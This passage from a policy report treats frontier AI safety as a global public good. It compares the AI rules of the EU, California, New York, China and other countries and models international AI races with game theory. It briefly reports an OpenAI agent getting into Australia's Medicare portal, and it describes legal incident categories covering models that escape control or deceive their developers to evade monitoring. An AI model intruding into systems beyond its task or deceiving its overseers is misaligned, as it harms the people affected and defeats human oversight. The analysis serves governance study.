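| **Limits on dangerous training** | Mutual restraint | Governments disagree about the danger |
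| **Incident-reporting formats** | Coordination | Countries have to file embarrassing reports |
| **Defences against misuse** | Mixed | Each country has to install a shared fix |

Fault-finding depends on total effort because different teams find different faults. Alignment research, which aims to make models pursue their developers' intended goals, is closer to a best-shot good, which depends on the most successful effort, since one reliable method could serve every developer. In practice it is probably a better-shot good, where the next-best efforts also count, because a second method would be valuable if the first had a hidden flaw. But a method protects people only where developers use it. If it makes models slower or more expensive, getting the most reluctant developer to adopt it becomes a weakest-link problem.

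A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A thief who wants a certain capability will look for the easiest place to steal it, so security is a weakest-link good among the holders of comparable models. Barrett classifies securing nuclear materials the same way. But if one company's model is much more capable than the others, its security still matters after a competitor's weaker model is stolen.

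Protection against misuse of released models depends on the weakest effort. Someone looking for help with an attack can try one model after another, so the most permissive model that is capable of helping determines how well the safeguards work. Protection against most accidents depends on the total effort. Other companies' care in building their agents didn't stop OpenAI's agent from getting into the Australian Medicare portal, but each company that makes its own agents more reliable reduces the total number of such incidents. If a single accident could be catastrophic for everyone, as a loss of control over a very capable model might be, the least careful developer determines the risk.

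One open release can make every developer's safeguards against misuse ineffective. Suppose that developers A, B and C have equally capable models with safeguards rated 9, 8 and 3, and that A publishes its weights. Users can download them and remove the safeguards, and A cannot recall the copies. Protection against a determined attacker falls from 3, C's level, to 0, even though A had the best safeguards. Persuading C to go from 3 to 5 would have been worthwhile before the release, but afterwards it would not stop anyone who can run A's model.

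How much this matters depends on the model. Releasing a model well below the frontier may add little to what attackers can already do, and some attacks need materials or skills that no model can provide. Releasing weights can weaken safeguards, but it also lets outside researchers look for faults. The argument for withholding weights is strongest where misuse could do severe damage and defenders would need a long time to prepare.

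Limits on dangerous training are also mutual restraint, but governments have to agree that the danger is real. Anomaly makes a similar point when he criticises Barrett for treating a ban on therapeutic cloning as a global public good. He argues that many people have no informed opinion on the subject and others may want the research. A government that expects a new model to cure diseases may see a limit on training as a loss rather than a contribution to safety. Incident-reporting formats are much less contentious because countries mainly need to choose the same one.

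Defences against misuse are the most varied group, and the one in which countries without frontier developers can do most. When a country fixes a vulnerability in a government server, it mainly protects itself. If the vulnerability is in software used worldwide, one good patch is enough for everyone, but every operator still has to install it. For biological threats, Sandler lists the surveillance of disease outbreaks as a weakest-link good and treats containing an outbreak as a weighted sum, in which some countries' efforts count for more than others'. Inspecting AI laboratories is an extreme case of a weighted sum, because the weight of a country with no laboratories is close to zero.

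### How two earlier papers sorted them

AI Impacts and Blomquist and colleagues both treat technical breakthroughs as depending on the single best effort. The 2016 AI Impacts essay compares controlling a superintelligence to asteroid defence, but only as long as countries are not racing each other. In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues put advances in robustness and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, in the same category.

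They differ more over the rest. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, and worried that one of them would take over and keep the benefits for itself or its allies, so it treated preventing this as mutual restraint. Blomquist and colleagues are more concerned with unsafe development anywhere, and class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods wherever developers build or deploy AI. Their approach fits the present better, since private companies build most frontier models, but it leaves out limits on what the leading states themselves may do.

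Their treatment of shared standards for assessing models is less convincing. They class these as an aggregate effort and compare them to the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals, where each country's cuts add to the total. But one capable team can write a good test, and choosing a common test is a coordination problem. Blomquist and colleagues also want broad participation so that developers cannot move to places with lighter rules. This is a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the least strict country.

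### When strong countries pay for weak ones

In the example with efforts of 9, 8 and 3, much of what A and B spend on a weakest-link good is wasted. If a unit of effort costs the same everywhere, A could cut its own effort from 9 to 5, pay for C to go from 3 to 5, and spend 2 units less in total. Everyone's protection would rise from 3 to 5, so A would have good reason to do this even if it cared nothing about C.

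Rich countries had this kind of interest in ending smallpox, and measles is similar. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication*, a systematic review, cites research which found that eradicating measles pays off globally in large part because rich countries would no longer have to trace and treat imported cases. It is less clear that eradication pays off for poorer countries acting alone. Rich countries that want eradication should expect to pay for some of it.

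But B gets the same extra protection whether or not it helps A pay. Sandler warns of free-riding in efforts to strengthen weak links, and the smallpox donors showed how serious it can be. Payment also works best when the weak country wants the result and lacks only the means. During the Nigerian boycott, the European Union declined to fund the national polio campaign because it thought the money would be wasted.

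For now, the links that matter most in frontier AI are in the few states that host frontier developers. The poorest countries are unlikely to be the weak links, because a country with no AI rules can still pose little risk if nobody trains, stores or runs a dangerous model there. If security or testing in the host states is poor, it is more likely because developers are rushing than because they lack money. To persuade a developer to slow down, a foreign government would have to offer more than the developer expects to gain by being early. Open releases would add weaker links, because the models could then run wherever there is enough computing power.

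Aid is harder still when the weak link is a rival. American help that made Chinese models more dependable could also make them more useful to China's armed forces, and Chinese help to America could carry the same risk for China. The donor would want to check whether its help was working, but the rival would be reluctant to let foreign engineers into its best laboratories. Helping a rival secure its model weights would also make it harder for the donor to spy on that rival.

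The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox during the Cold War, but mainly by supporting campaigns in other countries. Neither had to repair a weakness in the other's laboratories. The United States and China could do something similar by paying for better security in countries that are only beginning to host advanced models. They could also publish shutdown procedures and incident-response plans for each other's developers to use, though neither government could make the other's developers follow them.

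## What national and regional rules now require of frontier developers

As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed binding rules for frontier developers, although few of those developers are based there. The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety, so its developers' main domestic safety duties come from the states, above all California. China checks AI services before they reach the public, but mainly for harmful or forbidden content. Britain and Japan rely on cooperation, and South Korea has a binding law with very small fines.

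### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, wherever they built them. The law firm Steptoe describes two thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Office normally treats a model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. The Commission can also put a model below the second threshold in this group, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is useful because computation is only a rough guide to capability.

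*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out four of the extra duties. Developers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

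The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the European market, and developers have to assess it "at Union level". European lawmakers thus wrote only the benefits to Europe into the law, as the theory of public goods would predict. Other countries still benefit if a developer makes one safer version of its model and sells it everywhere.

Article 55 is short, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code has 12 commitments, 10 of them on safety and security. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that those 10 concern 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Under the Code, signatories should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.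 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Such a restriction could cost a large developer more than the fine.

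The Act sets higher fines for some other kinds of offence. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As a percentage of turnover, the maximum fine for selling a "nudification" app is therefore more than twice that for failing to test a frontier model. One reason may be that a ban is easier to define than adequate testing.

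So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

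A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48 reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of which came from Chinese companies. If a reply is inadequate, the AI Office's next step is to evaluate the model.

That will take expert staff. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The channels may matter more than their size suggests, because inspectors can use an engineer's tip to decide where to look.

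The Act is weakest on models that developers have not released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap by usually treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that runs part of its business on an unreleased frontier model may therefore come under the Act, while one still testing the model probably does not. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing evaluation and training runs, which sounds more like testing.

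### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, by contrast, developers write their own safety rules and the state enforces them. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

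A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. Unlike the EU's definition, this one covers victims anywhere.

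When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking its own framework is a violation, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But the developer may weaken those promises by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

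SB 53 is stronger than the AI Act on unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But the office has no power to inspect the models, so it depends on what the developers tell it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is limited to four cases. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk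 has materially increased.

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Even if a report had been required, OpenAI would have sent it to California rather than Australia. The statute lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

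The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The bad publicity from a lawsuit may worry the company more than the fine.

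California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders can see little of how it works because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The first public report on incidents is due from January 2027. Its information will be anonymised and aggregated, but it will give some idea of how many incidents developers report.

The law does not require an outside audit. An earlier draft would have required annual audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Lawmakers dropped this requirement but have since begun to build up the industry. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs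 McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, unregistered people may not sell the audits it covers, and auditors may not examine a company in which they have a financial interest, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Neither of these laws requires a developer to hire an auditor. An AI policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) sees them as the groundwork for later audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Setting rules for auditors before requiring audits is sensible, since a company that has to buy an audit will otherwise be tempted to choose the most lenient firm.

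Other states have taken up frontier safety, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It is stricter on reporting deadlines and repeat offences, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

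### Washington

The federal government has secured promises from developers but has not made them law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. It may still help, because an auditor inside a company can find problems that outsiders would miss.

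The federal government has tried harder to restrain the states than to regulate developers. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Federal pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

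Congress has been more reluctant. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

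In November, Trahan proposed to turn this limit into a "floor", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text of the new version is not yet public. The change has better prospects now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. A federal ceiling would weaken the only statutory safety duties that American developers have at home, unless Congress replaced them with equally strong ones.

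### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have no computation threshold. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is in effect a check before release, which neither California nor the EU requires developers to pass. The regulator has registered hundreds of services.

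Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the check requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers in sampled tests must be acceptable. The risks covered include political content that the government forbids, discrimination and infringement of privacy. These risks have little to do with whether an agent will break into a server, but the same procedure could test for that.

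The Interim Measures do not apply to research that a developer does not make available to the public. They leave penalties largely to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). General cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious network incidents.

China's commitments on frontier risks are mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their infrastructure and fund safety research. These promises resemble those of the White House Accord, and there is likewise no legal penalty for breaking them. A Chinese company may have stronger reasons than an American one to keep a promise that its government supports, but outsiders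 have few ways to check whether it does.

### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain hosts Google DeepMind but has no statute on frontier safety, and the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill for one. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. Its findings can help people far outside Britain, but the institute cannot demand access or order a developer to fix a fault.

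South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies with models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for managing safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. The government can investigate harm and give advice, and companies have a duty to cooperate.

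### The rules side by side

| | Who is covered | Testing before release | Outside audit | Incident reporting | Models used only inside the developer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: AI Act** | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Required | Not in the Act; outside evaluators under the voluntary Code | Without undue delay | Partly; research is exempt | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
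| **California: SB 53** | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500m | As the developer's own framework provides | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Risk summaries, normally every three months | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York: RAISE Act** | Same thresholds as California | As the developer's own framework provides | None | 72 hours | Through the developer's framework | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |
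| **US federal: White House Accord** | Six companies that signed | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary | No federal duty | No federal duty | None | Signed September 2026 |
| **China: Interim Measures** | Public services; no computation threshold | Security assessment and registration for influential services | None | Network incidents, under other laws | Exempt | 10m yuan, under other laws | August 2023 |
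| **UK** | No frontier statute | Voluntary, with the AI Security Institute | None | No frontier duty | No frontier duty | None | – |
| **South Korea: AI Basic Act** | At least 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment | None | Developer must have a system for managing incidents | No specific duty | 30m won | January 2026 |
| **Japan: AI law** | No threshold | None | None | None | None | None | 2025 |

Britain has no frontier statute, so no binding safety duty applies in every country that hosts a frontier developer. Elsewhere, if California stands for the United States, the closest thing to a common duty is some form of assessment around the time of release, though its content varies widely. The EU sets standards for the quality of the tests, California requires developers to follow and publish their own procedures, and China tests mainly for unacceptable answers.

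EU and California security requirements partly overlap. The EU requires developers to protect their models adequately, while California requires them to describe how they protect unreleased weights and then follow that description. The EU requirement is more useful because security across comparable models is only as strong as that of the least protected one, and a developer can't meet the requirement by accurately describing poor security.

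Among the laws in the table, only California's requires regular reports to a public authority on the risks of internal use. Only China requires certain services to pass a government check before the public can use them, and only the EU combines a right to evaluate frontier models with fines that grow with the developer's turnover.

None of these laws requires a licence to train a frontier model, sets a capability level at which training must stop, or obliges developers to warn a foreign government when their model has entered its systems. A duty to warn would cost developers less than most safety measures, and would have helped Australia directly.

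### One model built in California, another in China

Suppose a Californian company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in Europe. The company comes under both SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. It must tell the European Commission that it has such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. In California, it must publish a framework but does not need permission to train the model.

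While a frontier developer's own engineers are using a model, the developer must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The EU may have no authority over the model yet if it is still in development. The Medicare breach showed why this gap in EU oversight matters.

Before the European release, the company must test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds and secure the weights. It must also prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. In California, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. SB 53 lets developers include the report in a larger document, such as the "system card" that many already publish, so one set of tests can support much of the paperwork in both places. Neither authority has to approve the release, but the Commission can order changes or restrict sales afterwards.

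Suppose the model escapes the company's control and someone dies. The company must tell California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger. It must tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay, which the Code limits to 10 days after a death. From January, it must also tell New York within 72 hours. It will then be reporting the same event to three authorities, none of which is required to tell the others.

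A Chinese company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations probably has to pass the security assessment and register if it launches a chatbot at home. If it offers the model in Europe, the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the company has the same duties as its American competitor, even if it publishes the weights. California's SB 53 does not apply because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. With four times the computation, the model would meet the state's definition, which has no condition on where the developer is based, but California's attorney general might find it hard to sue a company in China.

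If the Chinese company keeps the model for internal use, neither the Interim Measures nor SB 53 covers it, and the AI Act is unlikely to. A Californian model used only internally would at least appear in a confidential summary. Other countries would know little about either model until it was released or caused an accident.

### Experiment or patchwork

This variety may suit a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate. At a panel in December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out approaches for Congress to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His Utah bill combines published safety plans, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

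California relies on disclosure and promises, the EU on prescribed duties and large fines, and China on checks before release. These approaches differ enough that governments can learn from comparing them, and if one proves useless or harmful, the others limit the damage. New York has already learned from California's law and drew on it for its own. Governor Gavin Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

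On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called for one national standard. He warned that states could define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

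Most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier safety, and the argument about small businesses is weak here because California and New York apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also pay for staff to fill in several reporting forms. Duplication would matter more if it used up the time of the few specialists who can test such models, or if two authorities required incompatible safeguards, but the laws in the table do not obviously do either.

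The gaps are more worrying. The EU regulates a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but California does not. California receives reports of some risks from internal models that the EU may never learn of. A developer can comply with both laws without telling a foreign government about an intrusion. A single set of US national rules would close none of these gaps unless it required more than the states do now.

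In November, the National Governors Association proposed a compromise: the federal government would oversee AI risks of national and international scope, and states would keep their authority over how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This would make frontier safety the responsibility of the federal government, which can negotiate with China and the European Union. But if Congress preempted state frontier safety laws and then failed to set its own rules, American developers would have fewer duties than they have today.

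Different rules are useful as experiments only if someone can compare the results. California will publish its incidents in aggregate, the European Commission has not published the replies to its requests, and Chinese companies' internal tests are largely hidden. If each authority counts different events and keeps the details secret, governments may learn very little in ten years about which rules prevent accidents. They could fix much of this by agreeing on what counts as an incident, without having to agree on anything else.

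## Competition between states and attempts at joint restraint

Governments would give up little by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, but they could lose a lead over a rival by slowing their own developers. A state that only free-rides still takes the precautions that are worthwhile for itself. In a race, it may drop even those, because every month of testing gives the rival a month to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

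### How beliefs about harm change the game

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are racing to build a very capable model and the prize is worth 10. The states share the prize equally if both are careful or both go fast. If only one goes fast, it takes the whole prize. The chance of disaster is 0 if both are careful, 0.2 if one goes fast and 0.3 if both do. A disaster destroys the prize and causes each state a further loss of D.

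If both states are careful, each gets 5. If only one goes fast, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2D, or 8 − 0.2D, and the careful state can expect −0.2D. If both go fast, each can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3D, or 3.5 − 0.3D.

| Cost of disaster | Both careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D = 10** | 5 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| **D = 20** | 5 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| **D = 40** | 5 | 0 | −8 | −8.5 |

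With D = 10, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race, and each ends up with 0.5 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one than the free-riding game, because a state that defects also adds to the danger its rival faces.

With D = 20, each state prefers care if the other is careful and speed if the other is fast. Care is the better bet only if a state thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to be careful. With D = 40, care is better whether or not the rival races. The states' preferences change at D = 15 and again at D = 35.

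The technology is the same in every row, so the two governments' problem depends on how much harm they expect. If they expect a harm of 10, they need something that changes the payoffs. At 20 they need to trust each other, and at 40 they need no agreement. Good evidence about the danger could therefore achieve more than years of negotiation.

But it has to convince both governments. If one believes that D is 40 and the other believes that it is 10, the first is careful and the second goes fast. The chance of disaster is then 20 per cent, and the second gets the whole prize if there is no disaster.

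### Why a close race is dangerous

States can usually choose how careful to be, and some have better developers than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

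A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which carries a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it is at least 1 ahead, it takes full precautions.

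Putting µ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that doesn't know how good it is can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take risks. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

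In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher than the other's by k, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Cutting corners buys much more in the second case, so decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when m is high, above about 6 in the paper's main example. In less decisive races, openness helps because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

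The early history of the atomic bomb fits this account. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans became more secretive and spent far more. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere.

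The missile race is a weaker example, because most of the American build-up came after the United States learned that it was ahead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a state taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and its arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965.

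They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state's precautions then protect against only part of the danger, and each state free-rides on the other's precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, safety can fall to 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered. This matters for AI because a developer can cause an accident without being in the lead.

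### Safety knowledge that makes matters worse

Better safety techniques can increase total risk if they lead states to move faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can either deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks or wait and learn more. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may do little good or even increase the total risk.

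The game above shows how this can happen. With D = 20, two states that trust each other are both careful, and there is no danger. Suppose researchers then find a way to reduce the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 if one state goes fast, and from 0.3 to 0.2 if both do. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 7 rather than 4, which is more than the 5 each state gets when both are careful. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 0 and being careful is worth −2. Both states therefore go fast, and the safety improvement raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 20 per cent.

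If D had been 10, the states would have been racing anyway, and the same discovery would have reduced the risk from 30 to 20 per cent. Sharing safety research with a rival is therefore most clearly useful when both sides are already taking the risks that it reduces. Much of today's safety research on AI agents seems to address such risks, since developers already deploy agents widely.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back until it catches up if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race is more dangerous. The results differ because a laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also gain knowledge by waiting, which lets it compete at less risk. Outsiders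 therefore can't assume that either hindering or helping a rival makes the world safer.

### Restraint when each side can respond

A race over several years gives each side time to react to the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to racing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. That risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

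As a hypothetical example, suppose the two firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced and by 10 per cent if both went no faster than safety research allowed. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, holding back is better for both only if that risk is above about 10 per cent. Most people would be horrified by a 9 per cent chance of disaster every year, but these firms would still prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits.

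Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, so the firms may race even though both would do better to slow down. Under pacing, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up.

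Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more attractive it is to cheat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually adds to the danger because teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so they learn only how close the race is. In a longer race, information also helps them detect cheating. Governments that want restraint should therefore worry less about publishing capability rankings than about keeping unreleased models hidden. California's summaries are confidential, so a rival in Beijing can't learn anything from them.

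The model has only two firms, although the results might also apply to the United States and China, according to the paper. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models states directly. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, the result is either much the same three games as in the table above or a fourth, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it.

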